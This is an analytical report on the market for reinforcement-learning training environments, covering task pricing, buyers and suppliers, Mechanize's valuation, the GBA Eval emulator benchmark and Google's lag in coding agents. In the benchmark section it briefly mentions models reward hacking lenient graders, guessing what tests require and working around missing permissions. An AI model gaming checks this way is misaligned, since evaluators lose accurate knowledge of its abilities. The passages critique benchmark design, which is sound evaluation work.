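| 20,000 (SWE-bench Verified) | $0.30 | $19.20 | $96 | $32 |
| 100,000 (advanced tasks, August 2025) | $1.50 | $96 | $480 | $160 |
| 500,000 (forecast for August 2026) | $7.50 | $480 | $2,400 | $800 |

The founders concluded that paying much less than about $500 for a task was already inefficient, and that labs would pay a few thousand dollars per task within about a year. They compared spending $2,400 on computing for a $100 task to putting cheap tyres on a Ferrari. They expected labs to shift from tasks generated by software or written by large numbers of low-paid contractors to tasks written by specialists who spend months on the work.

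RL yields little information per attempt, which strengthens this part of their case. A lab pays $7.50 for an attempt and gets only a pass-or-fail verdict, so a grader that is often wrong wastes a lot of money.

### From computing cost to a fair price

The argument gives a good reason for task prices to rise along with computing costs, but it doesn't show that the two should be similar in size. That depends on how much better a task becomes when the lab pays more for it. Suppose a task's training value is proportional to its price raised to the power *a*, where *a* is between 0 and 1. A lab with a fixed budget for tasks and computing then learns the most when it pays:

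price per task = computing cost per task × a ÷ (1 − a)

If doubling the price makes a task 41 per cent more valuable, *a* is 0.5 and the lab should pay the full $2,400. If doubling the price adds 23 per cent, *a* is 0.3 and the best price is about $1,030. If it adds only 7 per cent, *a* is 0.1 and the best price is about $270. The founders did not measure this effect, so their forecast relies on their judgement that careful work greatly improves a task. Their experience with faulty graders makes that plausible for long tasks, but less plausible for short ones that a few unit tests can check.

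The $15 price is also open to dispute. In the comments on *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up*, the post's author estimated that the founders' forecast was at least ten times too high for an average environment. One reason was that developers pay a marked-up price, which could easily be three times the lab's computing cost. Dividing by three lowers the lifetime cost from $2,400 to $800 and the forecast from a few thousand dollars to several hundred.

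The founders answered this in their original essay by arguing that a chip generating training attempts could be serving customers instead, so the lab gives up $15 of sales for every million tokens. This opportunity cost is the right measure when customers want more tokens than the lab's chips can supply. It is too high when some chips would otherwise be idle, or when the lab could sell more tokens only by cutting its price. The true figure for a task of this length is probably between $800 and $2,400, and closer to $2,400 when chips are scarce.

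The author's other reasons apply more to typical tasks than to the hardest ones. Labs also train on many smaller tasks, which use far fewer than 500,000 tokens per attempt. They can buy more computing from an industry that already works at scale, whereas finding and managing thousands of skilled task builders takes time. The author therefore expected labs to spend about a tenth as much on environments as on RL computing, but agreed that some high-quality tasks could justify Mechanize's prices.

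A commenter on a Redwood Research blog post thought its estimate of $10 to $1,000 in computing per task was 10 to 100 times too low. The commenter assumed about 100 rounds of training with about 100 attempts in each, or 10,000 attempts. But a lab normally spreads the attempts in a run over many tasks, so that total is little help in estimating the cost of a single task.

The August essay is also hard to reconcile with the plan the founders had published two months earlier. The plan's 6,000 years of continuous work is about 53 million hours. If each task represented an eight-hour day of human work, a lab would need about 6.6 million tasks. At Mechanize's pace of about a week per task, building them would occupy about 130,000 engineers for a year. If each task represented a month of work, 6,600 engineers might be enough, assuming that longer tasks took no longer to build. So the June plan needs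 either very long tasks or a lot of automation, while the August essay warns against cheap automation. Replication training could make the two easier to reconcile, because the original program can be used for part of the grading.

### What labs actually paid

The best public check on the forecast is Barber and Denain's interviews, published in early 2026, about halfway through the year the founders had allowed for it to come true. Several interviewees put the usual price at $200 to $2,000 a task. One interviewee, a founder, called $20,000 "rare but possible", and such prices came up for especially complex software engineering tasks.

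If it grew fivefold a year, the founders' computing cost per task would have been about $1,070 by then. The reported range includes that figure, so it is consistent with their reasoning but doesn't confirm it. The range is clearly below the few thousand dollars they forecast for August 2026, but that date was still half a year away.

The range of $200 to $2,000 is harder to interpret because it may or may not include exclusive tasks. Two founders independently said that a lab pays four to five times as much for a task that the supplier may not sell to anyone else. If the range covers only shared tasks, exclusive ones would cost between $800 and $10,000, and many would already have reached the forecast. That would not follow if the range includes both kinds.

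Newer evidence is indirect. By October 2026 recruiters were offering civil rights lawyers $400 an hour to train models, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). At that rate, six hours of a lawyer's time costs $2,400, not including the cost of building the software or checking the grader. *The Training Grounds* (2026) cites an average of about $4 for environments that coding agents write automatically, but adds that the tasks most useful for teaching long pieces of work are still expensive to build.

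The founders therefore seem to have been right about the hardest tasks but, at least up to early 2026, too optimistic about the price of ordinary ones. Labs also continued to use automatically generated tasks, which the founders had expected them to give up. Kourabi and Patel report that DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks extracted from GitHub, the website where programmers store and share code. They expected leading labs to combine such tasks with artificial bugs, which a program can insert into working code, for example by swapping the two branches of an if-else statement.

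### The buyers

The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on RL environments over the following year. At the prices Barber and Denain heard, $1 billion would buy between 500,000 and five million tasks. That is still a small amount compared with the cost of computing. Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI would spend about $19 billion on computing for research and development in 2026, roughly twice as much as the year before. The $19 billion covers much more than RL, so it can't be used to work out how much labs spend on computing for each dollar of tasks, but it is large enough that a lab could pay far more for tasks without greatly raising its total costs.

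Individual contracts were often worth six or seven figures a quarter. Some covered whole simulated applications. According to Kourabi and Patel, a copy of an ordinary website cost about $20,000, and OpenAI had bought hundreds of them to train its ChatGPT Agent. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned a price of about $300,000 for a faithful copy of a complex product such as the workplace chat program Slack.

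Kourabi and Patel believed the main buyers bought in different ways. Anthropic worked with more than a dozen environment companies, was often a new company's first customer, and sometimes advised it on how to build. They thought Anthropic wanted many interchangeable suppliers so that prices would fall, and that venture capital would cover part of the cost. OpenAI used fewer suppliers but spent more on data overall, and was building its own team to reduce its dependence on them. At Google DeepMind, researchers on separate teams made their own purchases, mainly for coding and computer use.

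Labs were also building more environments themselves. Doing so avoided the supplier's profit margin and kept their training plans private, and in some fields, such as AI research, they already employed the experts. But they still had reasons to buy. Established data companies could staff a large project faster than a lab could hire, and Barber and Denain's interviewees said it was harder to manage the builders and check their work than to find them.

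### The suppliers

By January 2026, Kourabi and Patel had counted more than 35 companies selling environments. Nearly all were at the earliest stage of funding, with fewer than 20 employees and no more than three customers. Kourabi and Patel listed Mechanize among the specialists in software engineering. Most companies sold through exclusive contracts, but Prime Intellect published its environments and ran a hub where others could publish theirs.

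The small companies competed with much larger ones that had started by supplying human-written data and expert labour. Scale AI had been among the largest, with revenue above $1.4 billion in 2024. After Meta absorbed most of it in 2025, several other labs largely stopped buying from it because they did not want Meta to see which data they valued most. Kourabi and Patel estimated Surge's sales at close to $1 billion a year, and Mercor was growing quickly.

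Mercor, which connects labs with more than five million experts, bought the environment startup Deeptune on 9 July 2026 for an undisclosed price. Mercor's experts write tasks and the rubrics for grading them, while Deeptune builds simulated versions of programs such as Excel and Salesforce. Mercor said in its announcement that "the constraint has shifted to the environments themselves" (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

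Deeptune had raised $43 million a few months earlier in a round led by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, announced in March (Lazarus, *Andreessen Horowitz backs Deeptune’s $43M Series A*, 2026). Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, had put in some of his own money. He later told Lazarus that the possibility of buying the company was "in a lot of ways the main motivation" (*AI unicorn Mercor acquires Deeptune after founder Brendan Foody backed the startup*, 2026).

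Mercor's sales reached an annual rate of $2 billion in June 2026, twice the previous year's figure. It was in early talks to raise money at a valuation of about $20 billion, up from $10 billion in October 2025. Mercor's revenue is a poor guide to what an environment startup can earn, because it sells many kinds of expert labour and has to pay the experts.

Mercor also had weaknesses. Its growth relied on the biggest AI companies, according to The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. Hackers stole an estimated four terabytes of its data in March, and it lost Meta as a customer as a result, according to Dina's *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (2026). Foody, however, told Lazarus that every leading lab had bought more since the breach and that Meta was still a customer.

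Investors continued to back newcomers. Bespoke Labs raised $40 million in July, partly from people working at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta (Dina, *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*, 2026). In October, after Google had hired from Mechanize, the startup Plato raised $16 million from investors including Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, to build simulated offices (Stanciuc, *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices*, 2026).

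### Mechanize's valuation in April 2026

Mechanize announced on 24 April 2026 that it had raised $9.1 million at a valuation of $500 million, including the new money. Distill Intelligence's *Latest Mechanize News & Updates* names the investors as Marco Mascorro, Devendra Chaplot and Adam D'Angelo, who runs Quora. They bought about 1.8 per cent of the company, so the valuation is weak evidence of what a buyer would have paid for all of it. The valuation was about a third of the sum reported a few months later during Google's talks.

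Mechanize does not appear to have published its revenue, but its way of working allows a rough estimate. If all of its approximately 35 employees built one task a week for 50 weeks, they would finish 1,750 a year. Selling each task once at $2,000 would bring in $3.5 million, and the valuation would be about 143 times that. At the rare price of $20,000, sales would be $35 million and the valuation about 14 times that. Three customers with contracts of $1 million a quarter each would bring in $12 million a year, which is between those two figures. These sums are only illustrative, because some employees do other work and Mechanize could sell the same task to several labs.

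The lower price would also barely make sense for Mechanize. An engineer on $200,000 a year costs about $4,000 a week in salary alone, twice the top of the usual price range. A company that spends a week of an engineer's time on each task must charge well above the going rate or sell each task more than once. A supplier of unusually hard coding tasks could do either, but the estimate shows how much the valuation depended on Mechanize's tasks being better than most others on the market.

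### Whether the business can last

An environment supplier helps make its own product obsolete. Once a model has learned a skill, labs no longer need tasks that teach it, and the model can produce cheap examples for training other models. Something similar happened to the low-paid workers who labelled text for earlier systems, when language models became better than they were at much of that work. Suppliers also face competition. Copies of the obvious websites already exist, coding agents make new ones easier to build, some environments are free, and the largest customers can build their own.

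The reply is that every improvement in the models creates demand for harder tasks. When a model can fix a known bug, labs want it to find an unknown one, and then to run a whole project. On this view, a company like Mechanize sells its ability to find out what the best models still can't do and to grade it fairly. For this reason, Erdil and colleagues expected teams with deep expertise and strict checking to keep a lasting advantage. *Trust me bro* also gives some reason to think that automation won't quickly put suppliers out of business, since AI systems will be able to help people substantially with mediocre environments before they can build good ones mostly on their own.

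This is a good answer to the claim that demand will disappear, and Mercor's growth and the new investments are consistent with it. It is less convincing about profits, because easy tasks can become almost free while hard ones stay expensive. A supplier therefore has to keep moving to harder work just to maintain its prices, and Anthropic keeps a large pool of suppliers to push those prices down.

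The reply also changes why a buyer would want such a company. If tasks stay useful for about a year, a team that builds 1,750 a year will never have many more than 1,750 that labs still want. Most of its future sales depend on tasks its engineers have yet to build, and those engineers could do the same work if a lab employed them.

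## GBA Eval, the public example of Mechanize's work, May 2026

Mechanize keeps its engineers' work for AI labs confidential, but on 2 May 2026 it published one task of the same kind, GBA Eval, in which a coding agent must write an emulator of the Game Boy Advance (GBA), a handheld console that Nintendo launched in 2001. *Introducing GBA Eval* (Yang, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2026) treats benchmarks and RL environments as nearly interchangeable, so the task shows both how Mechanize measures a model and what it might sell for training one. The post ends by inviting engineers who would enjoy building such things to apply for jobs.

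### Mechanize's complaint about public benchmarks

Yang and colleagues wanted to support a complaint Mechanize had been making for a year, that the usual coding benchmarks sometimes rate the best models too low and sometimes too high.

Broken tasks make scores too low. On SWE-bench Verified, the leading models had clustered around 80 per cent until shortly before the post appeared. OpenAI had examined a subset of the problems and found that nearly 60 per cent had tests that would reject correct solutions. How much this lowers the overall score depends on the size of the subset. If it were a quarter of the benchmark and the rest were sound, about 15 per cent of the benchmark would be faulty, and a model that solved everything correctly might score only 85 per cent. A higher score could mean that the model had guessed what the tests require or remembered the original fix from its training data.

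Yang and colleagues also pointed to APEX-SWE, where scores on some groups of tasks were flat or falling even though users reported that models had become much better. They conceded that this was not hard evidence, and later results made it look weaker. By June, according to Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026), Anthropic's new model had taken a large lead and scored 26 points higher than the older Opus 4.8 on the observability tasks. Broken tasks therefore can't have been the only thing holding scores down in May. Users may have noticed improvements that APEX-SWE doesn't test. Mercor, which publishes APEX-SWE, also competes with Mechanize for the labs' money, so neither company is a neutral judge of it.

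Scores come out too high when a model can cheat or the grader is too generous. The post mentions repositories whose history contains the solution or the grader's code, graders open to reward hacking, and vague rubrics. For example, if a rubric awards a point when a program "handles errors well", one grading model could award it for a single error message, while another might award it only if the program recovers.

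Some benchmarks also measure the wrong ability. If the prompt is ambiguous, the model has to guess which reading will earn the reward. If the model lacks a permission that the intended solution requires, it can score well only by finding a workaround. Guessing and improvising are real skills, but a lab that tests them learns little about whether its model can write a payment system.

Yang and colleagues say the best models do quite well on tasks of similar complexity when Mechanize grades them carefully, which suggests to them that the public benchmarks are at fault. OpenAI's findings make this plausible, but Mechanize has not published those tasks, and Mechanize itself judged them to be similar in complexity. Yang and colleagues also raise the obvious objection that faults are easy to point out and a good benchmark may be too expensive to build. They offer GBA Eval as an example of what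 the effort can produce.

### The assignment

The agent must write the emulator from scratch in Rust, a programming language often used for fast, low-level software, and compile it to WebAssembly, a compact format that web browsers can run. 智东西 reported the 24-hour limit, but Yang and colleagues' post doesn't mention a limit on time or tokens. The limit affects how to interpret the scores, because an agent that can do more testing and rewriting will usually produce a better program.

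An emulator imitates another machine closely enough to run that machine's software unchanged. A GBA emulator has to carry out the processor's instructions in order while drawing a 240-by-160-pixel picture about 60 times a second and generating sound. These tasks constantly affect one another. For example, a game may change the colours halfway down the screen, and if the emulated processor runs slightly too fast or too slow, the change appears on the wrong line.

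The task is close to the replication training that Mechanize's founders proposed in 2025. Such training still requires a lot of engineering work. For this task, the engineers had to find a fair way to compare two programs that play the same game.

### Replaying a game on two emulators

The comparison relies on the GBA's unusual lack of any source of randomness except the player's button presses. The console has no time-of-day clock or analogue stick, so a game's random numbers depend entirely on which buttons the player has pressed and exactly when. If someone restarts the game and presses the same buttons at the same moments, every enemy will do the same thing. Speedrunners, who try to finish games as fast as possible, use this to force lucky outcomes.

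A few cartridges contain extra hardware that breaks the rule. *WarioWare: Twisted!* senses when the player tilts the console, and *Boktai* measures sunlight. Mechanize left such games out of its tests.

Its engineers first record a sequence of button presses, such as one that gets through the first few levels of a game. The grading software then runs the game side by side on two emulators, the agent's candidate and a reference, Mesen2. For each frame, it sets the same buttons on both, lets both finish the frame, and compares the two pictures. A five-minute recording produces about 18,000 comparisons. The software can also compare the sound from the same run.

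Mesen2 is an open-source emulator with a reputation for accuracy. Mechanize added a small interface for setting the buttons, running a frame and reading the picture, along with the code that replays the recordings. It did not change the emulation.

Long recordings of button presses are very sensitive to small errors. The developer of the GBA emulator mGBA, endrift (2015), tried replaying one on real Nintendo hardware. After some hours of adjusting the recording to the console's timing, the game stayed in step for 200 seconds, through three stages and part of a fourth. More work extended this to just over six minutes. Then a slight difference in timing made a boss with random behaviour act differently, so the recorded presses no longer suited the fight.

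Other errors affect only one small part of a game. The emulator programmer Alyosha gives an example from *Fire Emblem*, a strategy series. Enemies near the bottom of the screen move as they do on a real console only if the emulator correctly imitates what happens when a game reads from an address where there is no memory. A person playing for fun might never notice the error, but it would show up in a replay of that battle.

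This sensitivity makes replay a demanding test, but it also makes fair scoring difficult. If a candidate makes one small timing error a minute into a six-minute recording, an enemy might turn left instead of right, and every later frame may differ from the reference even though the game is perfectly playable. A grader that counted only identical frames would then give a score of about 17 per cent. It is just as easy to score an emulator too highly, because games spend a lot of time on black screens and still title pages, which an emulator that barely works can match. Mechanize revised its grading strategy enough to write a separate post about the process.

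The idea of using recordings as tests is older than GBA Eval. In *GB TAS Verification as Test Automation for Gambatte Speedrun*, tikevin83 proposed checking Game Boy emulators with speedruns known to work on the real console. These checks would supplement the usual test programs, which don't exist for many systems, and catch new emulator versions that break recordings that used to work.

GBA Eval instead uses another emulator, Mesen2, as its standard. If Mesen2 gets a detail wrong, a candidate loses points for behaving like the real console and gains them for repeating the error. Alyosha has described Mesen as modern and accurate, but noted that its GBA part is relatively new. This probably matters little for today's models, because their emulators make far larger errors than Mesen2 does. It would matter more when comparing two models that both scored close to 100 per cent.

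### Hardware tests, sound and the overall score

Besides replay, GBA Eval has a procedural section and an audio section. Epoch AI, which includes the test in its public benchmark collection, explains that the procedural tests run small programs that check particular parts of the console's hardware, while the audio tests compare the candidate's sound with a reference's. Mesen2 is the reference for all three sections.

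Yang and colleagues say they use existing open-source test suites but don't name them. One well-known suite, the *Game Boy Advance Test Suite* on mGBA's forum, gives an idea of what such tests involve. It includes 1,256 tests of direct memory access, which copies data without occupying the processor. mGBA passed 1,232 of them, NO$GBA 1,060 and VBA-M 1,032. The last two failed roughly one test in six, although people had been playing games on them for years. An emulator can fail many hardware tests and still run most games, so it makes sense to test actual play as well.

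The overall score is a weighted average:

overall = (replay weight × replay score) + (procedural weight × procedural score) + (audio weight × audio score)

Replay has the largest weight. Suppose the weights were 0.6 for replay, 0.25 for the hardware tests and 0.15 for sound. An emulator with 10 per cent on replay, 80 on the hardware tests and 50 on sound would score 33.5 per cent overall, as would one with 50 on replay, 8 on the hardware tests and 10 on sound. The first imitates many parts of the console correctly but can hardly run a game, while the second gets well into several games despite many faults. Epoch AI also publishes the section scores, which are more informative than the total.

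### The scores

CodeSOTA's *GBA Eval*, a page from a company that ranks and builds training environments, lists ten models:

| Model | Developer | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 53% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Anthropic | 49% |
| Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 44% |
| Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 44% |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 32% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Google | 7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot AI | 1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 1% |
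| GLM-5.1 | Z.ai | 0% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | MiniMax | 0% |

The table has no date. It leaves out Opus 4.8, which Mercor had tested by 9 June, so the scores probably come from May or early June 2026. CodeSOTA shows each model's best public result, which favours any model that had more attempts.

OpenAI and Anthropic have the top five places, and no model scored between 7 and 32 per cent. The task itself may explain part of this gap. A game shows nothing useful until the emulator can run its opening instructions correctly, so one serious fault in the processor can ruin every replay. Fixing that fault may make many frames match at once. If so, the difference between 1 and 53 per cent overstates how far apart the models are in programming skill, though an emulator that can't start a game has still failed.

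The order at the top is less reliable. Opus 4.7 did no better than its predecessor, and both scored below Sonnet 4.6, a model from Anthropic's smaller, cheaper line. That could reflect luck in a few attempts or a quirk of this task, so it gives little reason to prefer Sonnet for other work.

CodeSOTA ranks GBA Eval fifth among environments by the spread between the best and worst models, and argues that a lab can still improve a model by training on a test that separates the leaders. The spread between models is poor evidence for this, because reinforcement learning compares several attempts by the same model. A better reason to expect improvement is that GBA Eval gives partial credit. If three attempts score 40, 44 and 48 per cent, training can reward the third more than the first, whereas a pass-or-fail grader would count all three as failures.

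Partial credit helps much less when all of a model's attempts score close to zero. The lab would probably have to start with smaller assignments, such as emulating the processor alone. Even with a stronger model, a group of 64 attempts at up to 24 hours each could take 64 days of combined running time.

### What one task can show

Yang and colleagues warn that the ranking doesn't necessarily reflect general ability in software engineering. They say a full benchmark would also cover work such as writing good tests, debugging, and changing large existing codebases. GBA Eval could be one test case in that benchmark's section on building complex software from scratch.

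Results from similar tests support the warning. In EmulatorBench, described in *Prime Agent* (2026), agents must build emulators for 16 game systems, also in Rust. They receive a specification and diagnostic tests, and work in an isolated environment with no existing emulator to copy. The *Prime Agent* system succeeded with the Sega Genesis and the Game Boy Color, but its runs with Anthropic's Opus unexpectedly failed, even though the model's commands had worked. Opus was among the better models on GBA Eval, though the software around the model was different, and the version of Opus may have been too. The two results are therefore compatible, but they show that a model's rank can change considerably between two tests that sound almost the same.

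GPT-5.5's 53 per cent on GBA Eval is an average of partial scores, so it doesn't mean that the model produces a finished emulator about half the time. In ProgramBench, a benchmark from Meta and Stanford, an agent gets a compiled program and its documentation and must build a working copy. Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, reported that GPT-5.5 led that benchmark by fully solving one of the 200 tasks (0.5 per cent), and that it came close on 13.5 per cent.

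Repeating GBA Eval would show how much a model's score varies between attempts, but not how the model would do on a different assignment. Even a few dozen tasks leave a lot of doubt about that. Android Developers' *Leaderboard Archive* (2026) records scores on Google's benchmark of 30 Android programming tasks. In November, Claude Sonnet 5.5 came first with 40 per cent, with a likely range of 24 to 56. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 23.3 per cent, well above the 8 per cent recorded for the smaller Gemini 3.8 Flash in September. These scores suggest that Google's models were improving but still behind on this kind of work, though they don't measure Gemini's progress at writing emulators.

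The choice of an emulator also limits what GBA Eval can show. *Research Update* (2025) by METR, which measures what AI systems can do, argues that models may be better at work that software can score automatically, because much of their training uses such scoring. If so, benchmarks scored this way would overstate how useful the models are in practice. No simple test can judge whether documentation is clear, for instance. GBA Eval measures how the emulator behaves, and a program that behaves well may still be very hard for another engineer to understand or change.

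The console also makes Mechanize's own job easier than usual, because it is deterministic, its correct behaviour is well known, and a good reference emulator is free. Most office software has none of these advantages. GBA Eval is therefore convincing evidence that Mechanize can build a careful grader for a long programming task, but weaker evidence about its tasks with simulated colleagues or written rubrics, where reasonable people might disagree about the score.

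Models may also have memorized code from existing emulators. Emulation General Wiki's *Game Boy Advance emulators* lists many open-source ones, including mGBA, SkyEmu and jgenesis, which all run in a browser. Memorization alone is clearly not enough to score well, since the models at the bottom of the table had probably seen much of the same code. But it could make the top models look better than they would on software nobody has written before.

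Mechanize both sells training material to leading AI labs and ranks their models. Its customer list is confidential, so outsiders can't tell which models had trained on its tasks. Buying similar tasks might improve a lab's score on GBA Eval, and a low score could persuade another lab to become a customer. Neither possibility is evidence of bias, and a benchmark maker's interest doesn't always decide the result. Google, for example, published a table with a competitor's model at the top. GBA Eval's use of an open-source reference emulator also leaves less room for favouritism than a panel of judges would.

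The other sites that publish the scores don't independently check them. CodeSOTA collects public results and sells training environments itself. Epoch AI, where the founders used to work, copies its figures from Mechanize's leaderboard. The best check would be for someone with no stake in the ranking to rerun the models and grade their emulators on games Mechanize did not choose.

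## Google's position in AI coding up to August 2026

Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 7 per cent on GBA Eval, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 53 per cent. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had already acknowledged that the company was "a bit behind" on coding agents and long tasks in a podcast interview recorded the day after Gemini 3.5 Flash was released in May (Hard Fork, *Sundar Pichai on A.I. Backlash, the Future of Work*, 2026). Google's models had led the field six months before the interview.

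### Why AI companies compete over coding

Coding agents bring in a lot of money. Anthropic opened its agent, Claude Code, to the general public in May 2025. By February 2026, Claude Code's sales had reached an annual rate of more than $2.5 billion, over twice the rate at the start of the year, according to an Anthropic statement reproduced in Willison (2026). That is about $210 million a month, more than the roughly $190 million a month that the whole company took in during the first half of 2025. Anthropic's revenue for that half was $1.16 billion, as Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*, reported from the company's stock market filing. Its revenue rose to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, though that total includes much besides Claude Code.

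OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had 1.6 million weekly users in early March, according to Fortune (2026), and more than 5 million on 2 June, according to OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026). Google's nearest equivalent is Antigravity, a platform where developers direct coding agents. Pichai told investors in July that it had more than 2.4 million weekly users, according to AllMind's transcript of the call. The companies may count users differently, but Google's figure was roughly half of what OpenAI had reported seven weeks earlier.

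Coding agents are also useful outside programming, because software that can read files, run commands and check its own results can also prepare a spreadsheet or sort legal documents. By June about a fifth of Codex's users were not developers, and OpenAI says its legal, finance and recruiting departments made Codex their main AI tool around April. In Sequoia Capital's *Google DeepMind's Logan Kilpatrick*, Kilpatrick said that the harness in Google's Antigravity, the software that gives a model its tools and carries out its commands, would also run agents in Search, the Gemini app and Google's cloud services. A weakness in coding agents could therefore affect products that have little to do with code.

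Pichai gave another reason why falling behind was harmful. Developers who use a coding agent every day generate data about where it fails. The lab can use that data to improve its next model, and the better model attracts more developers. Google had lacked a popular coding product to start this cycle. Search Engine Journal's *Pichai Says Google Is ‘A Bit Behind’ On Agentic Coding* connects his remarks with Antigravity 2.0, a desktop application Google announced in May. Pichai said use of Antigravity inside Google was doubling every week.

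Google's co-founder Sergey Brin told employees in the spring that better coding was a step towards AI that improves itself. He urged them to turn Google's models into "primary developers" of code, according to a leaked memo that Android Authority quoted from The Information's report.

### Google's models from November 2025 to August 2026

According to Nolan's account of Google DeepMind, *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (2026), Gemini 3 outperformed every rival when it was released in November 2025 and led OpenAI to declare an internal emergency. Google released its next flagship, Gemini 3.1 Pro, in February 2026, but its lead did not last. By April, Anthropic was previewing a more powerful model, Claude Mythos, and Google DeepMind had formed a special team to improve coding. Bloomberg's *Google Internal Politics Leave It Playing Catch-Up on AI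 Coding* (2026) reported on 21 April that Google was also trying to unite some of its separate coding projects.

On 19 May Google released Gemini 3.5 Flash, part of its line of small, fast and cheap models. It said 3.5 Pro, from its larger flagship line, would follow in June, but it didn't. In late June the company changed the training data to improve the model's coding, but the results were disappointing, according to a person who spoke to Bloomberg (cited in Search Engine Journal, *Google Delays Gemini 3.5 Pro Over Coding Issues*, 2026). A mid-July date also passed. By 10 August Nolan had counted three missed deadlines.

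Google updated the Flash line much faster, releasing 3.6 Flash in July, 3.7 Flash on 13 August and 3.8 Flash on 2 September. *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (Shao, 2026) repeats two explanations for the difference from the Wall Street Journal. Changing a small model takes less computing power, so several teams can try different ideas at once. Google had also discarded some versions of 3.5 Pro because they did not improve enough on Flash, so each better Flash model made the flagship harder to justify.

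Google published coding scores with its models. In the table below, the May figures come from Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026) and the August figures from Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026). The September figures come from independent tests that Shao reported. Terminal-bench tests agents on tasks they complete through a command line, while SWE-bench Pro and DeepSWE test them on changing existing software. FrontierCode has 100 tasks that require working code. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google launches Gemini 3.7 Flash for coding, AI agent projects* (2026), the code must also meet other requirements common in real projects.

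| Date (2026) | Test | Google | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | Terminal-bench 2.1 | 3.5 Flash: 76.2% | Opus 4.7: 66.1% | GPT-5.5: 78.2% |
| May | SWE-bench Pro | 3.5 Flash: 55.1% | Opus 4.7: 64.3% | GPT-5.5: 58.6% |
| August | Terminal-bench 2.1 | 3.7 Flash: 85.8% | Sonnet 5: 80.4% | GPT-5.6 Terra: 87.4% |
| August | Terminal-bench 3.0 | 3.7 Flash: 14.9% | Sonnet 5: 14.6% | GPT-5.6 Terra: 20.8% |
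| August | DeepSWE 1.1 | 3.7 Flash: 65.3% | Sonnet 5: 53.8% | GPT-5.6 Terra: 69.6% |
| August | FrontierCode 1.1 | 3.7 Flash: 43.6 | Sonnet 5: 42.7 | GPT-5.6 Terra: 41.3 |
| September | DeepSWE 1.1 | 3.8 Flash: about 74% | Opus 5: about 74% | not given |

In May, Google's standing against its rivals depended heavily on the test. Gemini 3.5 Flash was 2 points behind GPT-5.5 on Terminal-bench and well ahead of Opus 4.7, but it trailed Opus by 9 points on SWE-bench Pro. Anthropic soon widened that gap to 14 points with Opus 4.8, which scored 69.2 per cent according to PitchBook (2026). Google trailed by much more on GBA Eval, the longest of these tests. That result fits Pichai's view, given in his interview, that Google was good at producing a web page in one go but behind on long-running work in complicated codebases.

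Google's August scores were better than its reputation that month would suggest. Gemini 3.7 Flash beat Sonnet 5 on all four coding tests and GPT-5.6 Terra on one. It also cost less, at $3.75 per million output tokens compared with $10 for Sonnet and $12 for Terra, although Google's introductory price will double in January 2027. But Google chose the comparison and left out Anthropic's larger Opus and Mythos models.

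The September result partly makes up for that omission because it includes Opus 5, one of those larger models. The two systems' error ranges overlapped, and Gemini 3.8 Flash cost an average of $2.36 a task, compared with $11.84 for Opus 5. But 3.8 Flash ranked only tenth on a broader index of model ability from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. Google had nearly caught up on some coding tests with a small model, but it still had no new flagship.

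### What staff and reporters blamed

Three engineers told Nolan that 3.5 Pro was late because Google had failed to make coding a priority. One dated the mistake to the summer of 2025, when Google was preoccupied with protecting its search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat while its rivals worked on coding and agents. A DeepMind employee who had trained models gave a similar reason, though no date, in Axios' *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* (2026). Google spent heavily on coding in the summer of 2025, when it hired staff from the startup Windsurf and licensed its technology. The deal shows that somebody at Google saw the need, but the new team still had to compete for computing power and attention.

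Google had difficulty competing in AI coding. *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle* (Cai, 2026), a Reuters report based on interviews with seven people, describes a shortage of computing capacity and disagreements among Gemini's many project leaders. Two of the seven said the shortage and disagreements had left fewer resources for coding, and four blamed Google's bureaucracy for slow releases.

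*谷歌大跌5%*, a Chinese account by 杨 of Bloomberg's July report, gives more detail on the internal divisions. Google Cloud, Google DeepMind, the Android team and some consumer teams were each building their own coding tools. A former employee compared coordinating so many teams to boiling an ocean. Some engineers believed that people should write code. Google also restricted its staff's use of Gemini for programming at first, because it feared that its private code would leak into the training data. By the time it relaxed the rule, it had lost many chances to test the model on real work by thousands of its engineers.

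Google replied that AI now generates 75 per cent of its new code, which engineers review before it goes into use. This is evidence that the company had overcome much of the resistance, but not that Gemini was as good as Claude or Codex, since engineers who only have access to a weaker tool may still use it to write most of their code.

Staff also described exhaustion. One engineer told Nolan about working 60-hour weeks for a long time and said people burn out when every week is an emergency. Others were angry about an agreement in April that let the US Department of Defense use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful purpose. More than 580 employees signed a letter asking Pichai to reconsider it. Alex Turner, a safety researcher at DeepMind, resigned over the company's military work.

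In one week in June, Google lost Noam Shazeer, a co-leader of Gemini, to OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure program AlphaFold, to Anthropic. Two other AlphaFold researchers, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, also joined Anthropic. Employees told Nolan that people left for several reasons, including frustration that Google was behind and the chance to own shares in a rival before it went public. Google had offered some staff large bonuses to stay.

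Google disputed that morale was behind its models' shortcomings. It told Axios that a smaller proportion of its AI staff had left in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, and that more than 90 per cent of the people it offered AI jobs had accepted. These figures are good evidence against a mass exodus. They are less informative about the loss of a few people with unusual knowledge of how to train a large model, because an attrition rate counts someone like Shazeer the same as any other employee.

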